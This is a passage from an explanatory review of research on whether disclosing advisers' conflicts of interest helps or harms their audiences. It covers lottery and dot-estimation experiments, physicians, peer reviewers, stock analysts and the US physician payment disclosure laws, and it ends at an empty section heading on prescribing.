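Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later studied another pressure, the fear of seeming to accuse the adviser. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019) gives the example of a patient who turns down a doctor's suggestion to enter a clinical trial. Normally the doctor could put the refusal down to caution or to satisfaction with the current drug, but once the doctor has disclosed a referral fee, the refusal can look like an accusation of corruption. The researchers expect this fear to matter most where people assume the adviser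 is on their side, as in medicine, and the panhandler effect to be stronger with salespeople, whom customers already distrust.

In that paper's first experiment, 112 people online listened to a recording of a doctor who recommended a clinical trial. Those who also heard him disclose a referral fee worried more that, if they refused, he would think they considered him biased (3.13 against 2.41 on a five-point scale). They also trusted him less (3.68 against 4.02). Their stated likelihood of following the advice hardly differed (3.30 against 3.48), which suggests that the two reactions cancelled out. Participants only imagined being the patient. Across all four experiments, the worry persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or legally required, and whether the conflict was large or small. It eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

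The lottery experiments point to the same remedy. Third-party disclosure reduced the share choosing the worse lottery from 75% to 53% in Experiment 3. In Experiment 4, the share was lowest, at 43%, when choosers knew that the adviser was unaware of the disclosure. Choosers' trust was about the same whoever disclosed, so the information appears to lower trust, while hearing it from the adviser creates the pressure. Privacy also helped in Experiment 5, where 71% of choosers picked the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed, but only 41% stuck with it after the adviser left.

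These measures reduced the harm but produced no clear benefit. In the best result for third-party disclosure, 43% chose the worse lottery, about the same as the 42% who did so in Experiment 1 when the conflict was hidden. The prizes in those two experiments were similar. When choosers decided in private, disclosure still raised the share choosing the worse lottery from 12% to 42%. No comparison in the six experiments shows choosers doing better with disclosure than without it.

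Some choosers may have complied out of generosity, since they knew from the disclosure that a stranger would win something if they gave up a few dollars' worth of prizes. Sah and colleagues reply that third-party disclosure gave choosers the same chance to be generous but produced less compliance. Some choosers also changed their minds once they were alone, which suggests reluctance more than kindness. The evidence of regret is weaker. Of the experiments that compared disclosure with a hidden conflict, only Experiment 1 found that disclosure left choosers less pleased with their choice.

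Both kinds of pressure arise only when the audience meets the adviser, or at least expects the adviser to hear about the decision. They are therefore a larger problem in clinics and brokers' offices than in credit rating, where an investor who reads a rating on a screen has nobody to offend.

### When disclosure makes the adviser look better

Some audiences count a disclosure in the adviser's favour. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, examined blog posts in one field study and five experiments. The disclosures were short, clear and conspicuous, as regulators prefer, but other material in the post competed for attention. Readers who saw a disclosure trusted the blogger more than those who saw none, and thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor.

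The readers treated the disclosure as a sign of expertise, which is somewhat reasonable because a company has some reason to pay people who know its products. But this inference leads readers to adjust the rating up when they should adjust it down. If a blogger overrates a product by 10 points and readers add two more because the blogger seems expert, their estimate is 12 points too high. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure, so it may depend on skimming.

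By contrast, *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes*, an online experiment on sponsored product reviews, found that disclosure lowered trust in the reviewer. The choosers in the lottery experiments did not find advisers who disclosed more honest than those who did not. Attention may explain the difference, since a disclosure is hard to overlook when the adviser has handwritten it and is present.

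An adviser who reveals an awkward fact can also seem honest, but deserves no credit if the disclosure was required. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, tested whether it helps to tell people that the law requires the disclosure. Participants read an email in which an independent insurance agent recommended one of two identical car insurance policies from different companies, supposedly because the company offering it had better customer service. In some versions the agent also disclosed a higher commission on the recommended policy, and in some of those the agent added that the law required this disclosure.

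Participants discounted the recommendation when the agent disclosed the commission, and discounted it more when the agent mentioned the law, at least partly because they then found the agent less trustworthy. Mentioning the law takes only one sentence, but a larger discount is an improvement only if the audience was discounting too little. An honest agent whose company had better customer service would lose customers who should have listened. Mentioning the law is also unlikely to relieve the fear of accusing the adviser, which was just as strong in the medical experiments when the law required the disclosure.

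### Do expert readers do better?

Lay readers often overlook a vested interest. In the three experiments of *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read a scientific claim and then heard from a source who disagreed with it and sometimes had something to gain. The conflict affected the beliefs of 105 students but had little effect on those of 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. Doctors and scientists should do better, because they know the subject and journals print funding statements for their benefit.

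Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, presented 503 American internists with summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs, and 269 took part. The researchers varied the funding disclosure and how rigorous each trial was, for example in its size, dropout rate and blinding. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the participants knew that the trials were not real and that the study was about funding.

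The internists had more confidence in rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. They also marked down trials funded by drug companies and had the most confidence in those funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. But they marked down industry-funded trials "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies", Kesselheim said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2012). This concerned the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour should be a primary determinant of its credibility, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012).

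A uniform discount is a mistake if rigour limits bias. A company has fewer ways to shape the result of a large, blinded trial than of a small, open one, so the better trial deserves a smaller discount. A uniform discount also weakens a company's reason to pay for the better trial. Yet the internists had some reason to doubt even the best trials. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, note that industry-funded trials are more likely to favour the sponsor even after researchers take quality into account. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, cite internal company documents that show companies selectively reporting favourable results. A reader cannot tell from one summary which other results a company left unpublished. Because the drugs were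 invented, the study cannot show whether the internists discounted too much.

Doctors reacted much less to funding disclosures when they did not know that the study was about funding. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners a summary each of one of 75 real industry-funded trials, all of which had favoured the drug. Some summaries omitted the funding, some named the sponsor, and others named the sponsor and listed the authors' financial ties to industry. Doctors rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Compared with summaries that omitted the funding, confidence was 0.2 points higher when only the sponsor was named and 0.4 points lower when the authors' ties were listed too. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, and the results are compatible with a fall of up to 1.3 points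 for the fullest disclosure.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from 395 Dutch psychiatrists who read about an invented antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it did not, which was not a significant difference. Yet they agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results. They also rated a trial that favoured the new drug 0.81 points less credible than one that did not, regardless of who funded it.

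John and colleagues suggest why studies like Kesselheim's may overstate the effect of disclosure. Participants who read several summaries with different funding statements are likely to notice the funding, and they know that the "correct" response is to distrust industry. Kesselheim's internists may therefore have responded as they thought doctors should, whereas nobody drew the French and Dutch doctors' attention to the funding.

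John and colleagues therefore ran their own trial on 1,480 real manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. From 2014 to 2018 they randomly varied whether the 838 peer reviewers received the authors' full conflict disclosures. Reviewers did not know who the authors were, so the disclosures were their main source of information about conflicts. The main analysis used the 888 manuscripts that had at least one reviewer in each group, so it compared ratings of the same work with and without the disclosure.

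| Manuscripts | Number | Average rating with disclosure (out of 5) | Average rating without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Authors declared a conflict | 319 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| A company was among the funders | 115 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

Disclosure did not lower the ratings in any of these groups. The study was large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, which the journal's editors had previously given as the smallest that would change their decision on a manuscript. In the disclosure group, 78% of reviewers remembered seeing the information. Reviewers believed strongly that they could correct for a conflict if they knew about it. But when John and colleagues asked reviewers what rating they would have given in the other group, their answers were almost identical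 to their actual ratings. Of 221 reviewers who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the disclosure had not affected them at all.

The result does not prove that reviewers discounted too little. The journal's form counts any grant as a potential conflict, including money from governments, charities and universities, and for many of those the right discount may be close to zero. The 115 manuscripts with company funding are a better test. The data for these rule out a fall in scores of more than about a quarter of a point, although the researchers caution that they had too few manuscripts to compare types of funder. If industry funding biases research as much as earlier studies suggest, reviewers who ignore it probably discount too little.

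John and colleagues find the reviewers' inaction unsurprising because nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure. A reviewer who learns that a company paid an author could recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or ask for another expert, and there is no consensus on which is right. They suggest that editors could routinely send manuscripts with serious conflicts to an additional reviewer or a specialist in research methods. Unlike a fixed discount, this closer checking can separate good work from bad.

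### Small and large investors

Stock analysts provide a test outside the laboratory. Their recommendations usually run from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and they have reason to be generous because favorable recommendations bring in trading business and keep company managers friendly. Affiliated analysts, who work for a bank that has underwritten the company's shares (helped sell them to investors), have a further reason, because their employer wants more of that company's business.

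Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, compared how large and small investors on the New York Stock Exchange reacted to recommendations. Their working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), describes the method. Trades below $20,000 stood for individuals and trades above $50,000 for institutions such as pension funds, with those in between left out. For each group, the researchers counted how many trades the buyer had initiated and how many the seller had, and calculated an imbalance:

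trade imbalance = (buys − sells) ÷ (buys + sells)

They then compared each day's imbalance with what was normal for that stock and that year.

Of the 121,130 recommendations analysts issued between 1993 and 2002, fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale where 3 means "hold" and 4 means "buy", unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76 and affiliated analysts about a quarter of a point more. Large investors behaved as though each recommendation were less favorable than its label, while small investors took the labels literally.

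| Analyst's recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No reaction |

Large investors discounted affiliated analysts' recommendations even more than unaffiliated analysts', while small investors made no such distinction. Portfolios that followed the recommendations literally underperformed the market, and those that followed affiliated analysts did worse than those that followed unaffiliated ones.

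Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that the effort of finding out which analysts were affiliated does not fully explain how small investors behaved. Anyone who followed recommendations could have noticed that analysts almost never said "sell", and could have taken "hold" as bad news without knowing which firms had underwritten which stocks. Some brokerage firms never underwrote anything, so they were easy to recognise as independent, and their recommendations were the least inflated. Small investors did not respond to those firms' advice with any unusual buying or selling.

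The working paper attributes institutional investors' better judgement to specialisation, repetition and frequent feedback, and to competition that drives out funds that invest badly. These investors had a long record of recommendations and could compare each one with what the share price did next. Peer reviewers and doctors are also specialists, but they rarely find out how far a sponsor's money shifted a particular study, which may be why their expertise did not make them good at discounting conflicts in their field.

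That explanation is plausible but unproven. Institutions do their own research on companies, so they may have ignored a "buy" because they disagreed with it, not because they suspected the analyst's motives. They discounted affiliated analysts' recommendations more heavily, which suggests suspicion, but those recommendations also performed worse, so institutions might have avoided them through good research alone.

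## When does disclosure make advice less biased?

In some experiments, disclosure made advice less biased when advisers could refuse the conflict, expected punishment for bad advice, had a reputation to protect, or saw their work as serving clients. The evidence is best for conflicts that advisers can refuse. Competition fits the pattern least well, because in one experiment it kept advice honest by itself and adding disclosure introduced a small bias. Cain and Banker also object that several of the favourable experiments involve obvious lies, and so reveal little about professionals who do not know they are biased.

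### Conflicts that advisers can refuse

Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments with the same task. An adviser saw a grid of 900 dots, some filled and some clear, and learned exactly how many were filled. An estimator saw only nine of the dots, received a number from the adviser, and earned $5 for guessing within 10 of the true number of filled dots. The adviser and estimator never met.

In Experiment 1, the 97 advisers could not avoid the conflict. Each adviser earned $5 if the estimator guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure backfired, as it had with the coin jars. Estimators trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict, yet their guesses were 100 dots too high on average, compared with 14 for estimators who did not know.

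In Experiment 2, each of 101 new advisers chose between being paid $5 if the estimator was accurate and $10 if the estimator overshot by at least 100 dots. Experiment 3 repeated this with 248 university alumni as advisers and students as estimators, and added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose how they were paid.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers who refused the conflict | Average bias in advice (dots) | Estimators within 10 dots | Estimators' earnings |
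|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict imposed | None | | 29 | 28% | $1.37 |
| | Mandatory | | 92 | 13% | $0.65 |
| 2. Conflict optional | None | 37% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| | Mandatory | 67% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
| 3. Conflict optional | None | 61% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
| | Mandatory | 84% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| | Voluntary | 76% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

When advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure led many more of them to refuse it, and estimators were more accurate and earned more. The losses in accuracy and earnings in Experiment 1 narrowly missed statistical significance, but the gains in the other two experiments were clearly significant.

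Disclosure did not make advisers who still took the conflict more honest. In Experiment 3, advisers who took it inflated their advice by 144 dots when the estimator would not find out and by 146 when they had to disclose it. Advisers who refused it were accurate to within a dot on average. Average bias therefore fell from 57 dots to 23 only because fewer advisers took the conflict, 16% instead of 39%.

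The warning did little to help estimators who still got a conflicted adviser. With mandatory disclosure, they trusted the advice less than other estimators did, but they guessed 93 dots too high, compared with 89 for those who did not know about the conflict. A disclosure rule like this one protects people by making conflicted advisers rarer, so it offers little protection to someone who cannot choose an adviser and whose adviser has already taken the money.

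These advisers did not become more biased when they had to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing is less likely when people have chosen the conflict themselves, since it is harder to feel honest about a conflict they could have avoided. But only 17 advisers in Experiment 2 and 14 in Experiment 3 took a conflict that they had to disclose, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

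Most advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason (74% in Experiment 2 and 56% in Experiment 3). These figures probably overstate the role of conscience, because advisers gave their reasons after choosing and people tend to describe their own choices favorably. But the advisers who refused did give up money. In Experiment 2, they earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted the conflict.

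Advisers lost fairly little money by refusing a conflict of interest, because the experimenters paid them for accuracy instead. Advisers with no other source of income would probably refuse less often.

Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure gives advisers more reason to refuse a benefit as the benefit gets more tempting, because it also gets more embarrassing to reveal. Few patients would mind that a doctor had accepted free pens, so the doctor loses little by declaring them, but also loses little by refusing them. A holiday paid for by a drug company is much more tempting, but also more damaging to disclose. This works only if the disclosure shows how big the benefit was. A statement that an adviser "has received support from industry" could describe either the pens or the holiday.

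### Does the disclosure have to be mandatory?

Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as mandatory disclosure in Experiment 3. All 65 advisers who refused the conflict chose to disclose that, most of them to show they were trustworthy. Eleven of the 20 who accepted the conflict also disclosed it. Seven of those 11 gave ethical reasons, such as the estimator's right to know, and two said the estimator would have guessed anyway.

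But the experimenters told each estimator when an adviser had declined to disclose, and the advisers knew that they would. In ordinary life nobody tells the audience that a disclosure is missing, and the filmgoers who overlooked the absence of early reviews suggest that many people would not notice by themselves. Experiment 3 therefore probably shows voluntary disclosure at its best.

Another experiment, Kartal and Tremewan's *An offer you can refuse* (2018), found a larger gap between the two. A decision-maker has to choose between two policies, and an adviser knows which is right. The adviser may accept a payment from a sponsor but must then recommend the sponsor's policy. Taking the money does no harm if the sponsor's policy is the right one, just as a company-funded researcher may report honest results.

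In one model, without disclosure, every adviser takes the payment and recommends the sponsor's policy, so decision-makers learn nothing from the advice. The same can happen with disclosure if decision-makers ignore it. But disclosure also makes a better outcome possible, in which decision-makers assume that anyone who took the money is dishonest and choose the other policy. Advisers then refuse the payment even when the sponsor's policy is the right one, because taking the money would ruin their credibility.

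The better outcome in Kartal and Tremewan's model depends on decision-makers being unfair to an honest adviser who took the money, because this prejudice deters advisers from taking it. Opponents of funding disclosure complain about the same prejudice. When the US workplace safety agency asked people who submitted evidence on silica dust to reveal their funders, several senators objected that the information would bias the agency.

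In Kartal and Tremewan's experiment, mandatory disclosure made decisions more accurate when the sponsor's policy was wrong and made no difference when it was right. The evidence for voluntary disclosure was weaker. There was no sign of moral licensing, but the benefits of disclosure faded over time. Many decision-makers distrusted advisers who had taken the payment, but most did not, and advisers gradually learned that they could take the money and still be believed. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers gave advice only once and had no chance to learn this, so their results may overstate how long advisers would keep refusing conflicts.

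### An audience that can punish

Advisers may also behave better if the people they advise know about the conflict and can punish them. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested this with 202 students, half as advisers and half as investors. Each investor had 100 points, worth $10, and could put any number of them into a risky asset. Investors also had to guess the asset's value, which ranged from 1 to 100. Their investment doubled if the guess was within 10 of the true value and halved otherwise.

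Advisers knew that the asset's value lay between 26 and 50, so the best unbiased advice was 38. The true value was 32. Advisers received 100 points, plus 40% of the investor's guess if the investor put anything into the asset. Each pair interacted once, anonymously.

In half of the sessions, investors could choose to punish bad advice before they knew how their investment had turned out. If an investor chose to punish and then lost money, the investor paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the advice had been more than 10 away from the true value. Punishing earned the investor no points.

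| | Advisers' bias | Investors' error | Investors' earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no punishment | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| No disclosure, punishment possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure, no punishment | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure, punishment possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Advice was least biased, and investors did best, when they knew about the conflict and could also punish the adviser. Church and Kuang found significant differences on all three measures between this group and the other three combined. Disclosure by itself did not increase bias, contrary to the coin-jar result. Church and Kuang suggest that this was because investors could walk away, which the students valuing coin jars could not do. When investors knew of the conflict but could not punish the adviser, 22% of them invested nothing, which left the adviser without a bonus. Everyone invested when there was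 neither disclosure nor punishment.

The case for adding punishment to disclosure is weaker than it looks in the table. In the two groups with disclosure, bias was 15 without punishment and 10 with it. That gap could easily be chance, because each group had only 21 to 31 pairs and advisers within each group varied a great deal. The experiment supports combining disclosure with punishment over doing nothing, but it does not establish how much each contributed.

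It is also unclear why the threat worked, because few investors were willing to carry it out. Only 15% of those who knew about the conflict chose to punish, compared with 29% of those who did not know, and the difference was not significant. An adviser who suggested 60 instead of 38 gained 8.8 points if the investor copied the suggestion, while a 15% chance of losing 25 points meant an expected loss of less than 4. An adviser who knew how rarely investors punished would therefore have gone on exaggerating. Advisers apparently feared punishment more than they needed to, and they played only once, so they never found that out. With repetition, the threat's effect might have faded, as it did in Kartal and Tremewan's study.

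Church and Kuang acknowledge, as another limit, that their rules defined bad advice exactly and always punished it. In a real market, an investor who loses money often cannot tell whether the cause was biased advice or bad luck.

### Reputation and competition

Advisers more often risk their reputation than a formal fine. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, replicated the coin-jar finding that disclosure can make advice more biased, but the effect shrank, and sometimes reversed, as advisers gained experience and could build a reputation. An earlier version, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (Koch and Schmidt, 2006), suggested that the harm might be an artefact of inexperienced participants, and so matter less in auditing, where the main people involved are experienced.

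However, Koch and Schmidt also found that hiding the conflict can help advisers build reputations. One possible explanation is that an audience that has learned to distrust an adviser may ignore even good advice, which leaves the adviser little reason to build a record of accuracy. Disclosure could then weaken the concern for reputation that was keeping advice honest.

Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found a similar result in a small market for advice. In each round, a client chose between two jars of coins without seeing them, relying on an adviser who had seen pictures of both. Two advisers competed for the same two clients. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who picked them, and another 50 cents if that client then chose Jar A. Afterwards the client learned the value of the chosen jar, and the value of the other to within $2, and gave the adviser one to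 five stars. Later clients saw the adviser's average rating.

This went on for 29 rounds, divided into four blocks so that advisers with bad ratings could start again. A one-star lead over the rival made a client about 32 percentage points more likely to pick an adviser.

Deck and Tracy measured bias by comparing an adviser's valuations of the same jar when it was Jar A, which carried the bonus, and when it was Jar B, which did not. Without disclosure, advisers valued a jar 11 cents lower as Jar A than as Jar B, a difference that was not significant, so competition seems to have kept them honest. When clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher as Jar A. The researchers conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

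A bias of 52 cents is small for jars worth about $18, and clients could not have detected it, since people in a separate test undervalued the jars by more than $3 on average. Disclosure had a larger effect on the clients. Given the same pair of valuations, clients who knew about the bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose Jar A, the one that paid the adviser. The researchers estimated that the extra 52 cents would have changed only about 4% of choices. The clients may have misunderstood the conflict or wanted to help the adviser, as some people choosing lotteries in Sah and colleagues' research may have.

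This is weak evidence against disclosure. Only 36 people acted as advisers, 18 of them with disclosure, and a programming error kept some of them from seeing a given jar in both positions. The 52-cent difference is clearly significant if each pair of valuations is treated as independent, but only marginally significant when Deck and Tracy account for the same few people having made all of them. They also note that most of an adviser's income came from being picked, so the bonus was a weak temptation. A larger bonus might have overcome the fear of a bad rating even without disclosure.

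Koch and Schmidt found that experience and reputation could undo the harm from disclosure, while Deck and Tracy found that some harm remained after many rounds. The results may differ because Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so feedback could expose a false report. Deck and Tracy chose jars of coins because an adviser could always claim to have made an honest mistake. Clients can use ratings to punish advisers for large errors, but not easily for a steady bias that is smaller than the usual error.

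### Professional norms

Students playing advisers in a laboratory have no professional code to follow, and disclosure may work differently on people who have one. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) reports a series of studies of advisers with money at stake, in which disclosure made advice more biased in some studies and less biased in others. She argues that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers how people in their position are expected to behave, and that they then move towards that expectation, whether it is good or bad.

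Among participants who were only playing the role of adviser, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice, where they thought self-interest was normal, and to reduce it in medical advice, where they expected advisers to put patients first. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias in both fields. These results are consistent with Sah's finding that volunteers recommended fewer commission-paying funds after a reminder to put clients first.

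Cambridge Judge Business School's *Calories and conflict* (2021), an account of a talk by Sah, compares disclosure to calorie labels. A label reminds diners to think about nutrition, but some then eat more of a food because they wrongly believe it is healthy. Similarly, disclosure prompts an adviser to ask what "a person like me" does in this situation. A doctor may answer that patients come first, while a salesperson under pressure to meet a target may answer that everyone here looks after themselves.

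If Sah is right, the same disclosure rule could help in a hospital and do harm on a sales floor. Where self-interest is the norm, she advises changing the norm before introducing disclosure, though that is much harder than passing a disclosure rule.

The results for professionals are encouraging, but the participants knew that a researcher would see their answers. A financial adviser may follow the official code in a study and a different, unofficial one at work. Most financial firms tell their staff to put clients first, but Sah's argument depends on the norm that staff believe their colleagues follow.

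### The objection that the lies are too obvious

Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite Church and Kuang, Koch and Schmidt, and Sah as cases where disclosure improved advice. Cain and Banker object that disclosure helped in all three only because it came with unusually clear evidence of intentional lying.

Feedback could reveal that Koch and Schmidt's advisers had lied, and Church and Kuang's advisers faced an automatic fine if the investor had requested one.

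One criticism of Sah's studies is that, in some of them, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, while the financial advisers had room to claim they were giving an honest opinion. The medical advisers might therefore have behaved better because they had no excuse, rather than because of medical norms. In other versions, neither group had that excuse. Cain and Banker accept that medical norms made a difference in those versions, but only to how often people lied on purpose.

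More fundamentally, Cain and Banker argue that bias in medicine is mostly unintentional. When the best treatment is unclear, a doctor who sincerely wants the best for a patient can easily settle on the one that pays the doctor. They suggest that many doctors with ties to opioid makers reasonably, or at least plausibly, believed that the drugs were right for their patients' pain. Because these doctors were not lying, feedback would not expose them and they would not fear a fine for lying.

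This objection is persuasive about fines and feedback but weaker against the findings on conflicts that advisers can refuse, which Cain and Banker do not discuss. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers also knew the right answer, so those who misled estimators did so on purpose. But advisers do not need to notice bias in themselves to refuse a payment. A doctor who is certain that free dinners do not influence her prescriptions may still turn them down because she does not want patients to read about them. Refusal is therefore the most plausible way for disclosure to reduce unconscious bias, provided the audience is suspicious enough to make the payment embarrassing.

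### Can norms reach unconscious bias?

According to the Cambridge account of Sah's talk, professionals may follow a standard when reminded of it even if they have little awareness of their own bias. If disclosure reminds a doctor of a rule that she must try the cheaper drug first or ask a colleague about an unusual prescription, her advice could improve even if she never admits that the money influenced her. *Policy solutions to conflicts of interest* (2017) similarly argues that where conflicts cannot be eliminated, changing professional norms is more likely to succeed than the usual remedies, which rest on mistaken ideas about the psychology involved.

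The reply works better for some norms than for others. Cain and Banker's sincere doctor already believes that she is putting the patient first, so if reminded to do so, she would agree and prescribe the same drug. A norm that specifies an action, such as getting a second opinion before enrolling a patient in a trial that pays a referral fee, does not depend on her judgement of her own motives.

Sah (2024), in *Deep Professionalism*, cites research linking a strong sense of professionalism to more unethical behaviour. She still supports norms but argues that doctors also need to understand accurately how their self-image forms. People who are confident that they are good professionals may see less need for safeguards, and a disclosure that reminds them of their integrity could make them less careful.

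None of these studies gave advisers a conflict that shifted their sincere opinion and then tested whether disclosure shifted it back. In the dot experiments and in Church and Kuang's market, the researchers gave advisers the truth or a range around it so they could measure departures from it. To test the norms reply, researchers would instead have to let advisers form their own opinions. They could ask professionals to judge hard cases with no agreed answer, randomly assign some of them a payment for one conclusion, and compare their private opinions with and without a duty to disclose.

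## What happened when disclosure was required of doctors, analysts and brokers?

US laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public seem to have reduced small payments and slightly reduced the prescribing of brand-name drugs. Few patients look at the data, and in a randomised trial, patients who learned of their own doctor's payments trusted the doctor as much as before. In a government test, a proposed disclosure for mortgage brokers led some borrowers to choose the costlier loan. Regulators of auditors, stock analysts and rating agencies introduced disclosure alongside stricter reforms, so the effect of disclosure alone is much harder to measure.

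### How the payment laws work

Drug companies pay doctors to give talks, offer advice and run research, and also buy them meals and travel. Before 2013 a handful of states made companies report these payments. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) compares the state laws, which had little in common. West Virginia released only totals, without doctors' names, while Massachusetts published each payment of $50 or more online with the recipient's name.

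Congress passed a national version, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, in 2010. Companies had to start recording payments in August 2013, and the government first published them on its Open Payments website in September 2014. The law covers payments of $10 or more, and since 2021 it has included payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Most other countries with such databases leave them to drug industry associations, and many let doctors opt out, according to the review *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*. In the UK, companies name the recipient for only an estimated 55% of payments.

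Nobody assigned these laws to states at random, so researchers compare trends:

effect of the law = change where the law is new − change where it is not

If brand-name prescriptions fall by 10% in a state with a new disclosure law and by 4% in a neighboring state without one, the law's estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if prescriptions would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both states and nothing else changed in either.

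State laws often combined disclosure with other rules, so their effects are hard to attribute to disclosure alone. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, the three states that published payments to individual doctors, also banned or limited gifts. Massachusetts made companies adopt a code of conduct, train their staff and audit themselves. If doctors in those states accepted fewer free lunches, the gift rules could be the reason. The federal law requires only reporting, so studies of it are a cleaner test of disclosure.

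### Which payments doctors accepted

The effect of disclosure on payments is hard to measure because states without disclosure usually have no payment records. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, avoided this problem by using data from 12 drug companies, most of which had to publish their payments in every state under legal settlements. The data cover $316 million paid to about 317,000 doctors between 2009 and 2011.

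| State law | Public disclosure | Reports to the state only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who accepted any payment | 11% | 37% | 42% |
| Average payment per doctor, counting those paid nothing | $221 | $334 | $411 |
| Average payment per paid doctor | $2,436 | $1,467 | $1,340 |

After adjusting for other differences between the states, Chen and colleagues estimate that payments per doctor were about 39% lower with public disclosure than with no law. (They report 49%, which is the unconverted coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of payments.) In states that required similar paperwork but kept the reports confidential, payments did not differ significantly from those in states with no law. The prospect of publicity therefore seems to matter more than the paperwork.

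The fall was in small payments. Among all doctors in the public-disclosure states, payments to those who received $100 a year or less were 25% lower than elsewhere, while payments to those who received more than $100 were 54% higher. Speaking fees and meals made up a smaller share of the money there, and consulting fees made up a larger share.

This is nearly the opposite of Sah and Loewenstein's argument that disclosure should discourage large benefits most, because they are the most embarrassing to reveal. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors want more money if the payments will be public, so companies pay more to the doctors they value most and stop paying the rest. A consulting contract may also be easier to defend to a patient than a dinner.

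But the rise in large payments may not mean that anyone was paid more. Suppose ten doctors each receive $150 and an eleventh receives $5,000, for an average of $591. If nine of the ten stop taking payments, the average for the two still paid rises to $2,575, although neither is paid more than before. When Chen and colleagues followed the same doctors over time, those in public-disclosure states did receive more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

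The Massachusetts law and its gift ban took effect in 2009, but the state did not put payments online until November 2010, which makes it possible to separate the effect of publicity from that of the ban. After the payments went online, payments per doctor fell by 36% relative to other states. Payments to doctors who received less than $100 fell by 7%, and payments to those who received more rose by 69%. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis as though each other state had been the one to publish, between 5% and 10% of those states showed a fall in total payments at least as large. They also had no earlier data to show whether payments in Massachusetts were already following a different trend. For both reasons, the evidence that publication reduced payments is only suggestive.

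Minnesota required companies to report payments of $100 or more to doctors. The data include 18 payments of $99 there and three of $100, compared with 2,806 and 2,260 in states without disclosure. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors avoid payments the public can see. But companies trimming payments to avoid reporting them would produce the same pattern, and 21 payments is a very small sample.

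Studies of the federal law disagree about small payments. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure, with the states that border them. After the federal law, about 890 fewer doctors a year in the average neighbouring state accepted meals from four large drug companies, relative to each comparison state. Spending on travel did not change significantly. However, legal settlements had already led these companies to publish their payments, so the study measures what a national database added to disclosures that journalists were already collecting. Massachusetts also eased its ban on meals in 2012, which could have made its neighbours' spending seem to fall by comparison.

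*Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* reports a different pattern among orthopaedic surgeons paid by makers of hip and knee implants. A 2007 settlement had already made those companies disclose payments, which gave the researchers a record from before the federal law. After the law, surgeons received more payments, mainly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller. The study found no differential change in research payments. The researchers call their design imperfect because reliable records from before the law are scarce. If the older records missed some small meals, the increase could be partly an artefact.

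Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, studied the national roll-out of payment disclosure and found that popular doctors and heavy prescribers, who matter most to drug companies, continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees. If those fees bias prescribing, a law that mostly removes free meals will leave much of the bias in place.

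### What doctors prescribed

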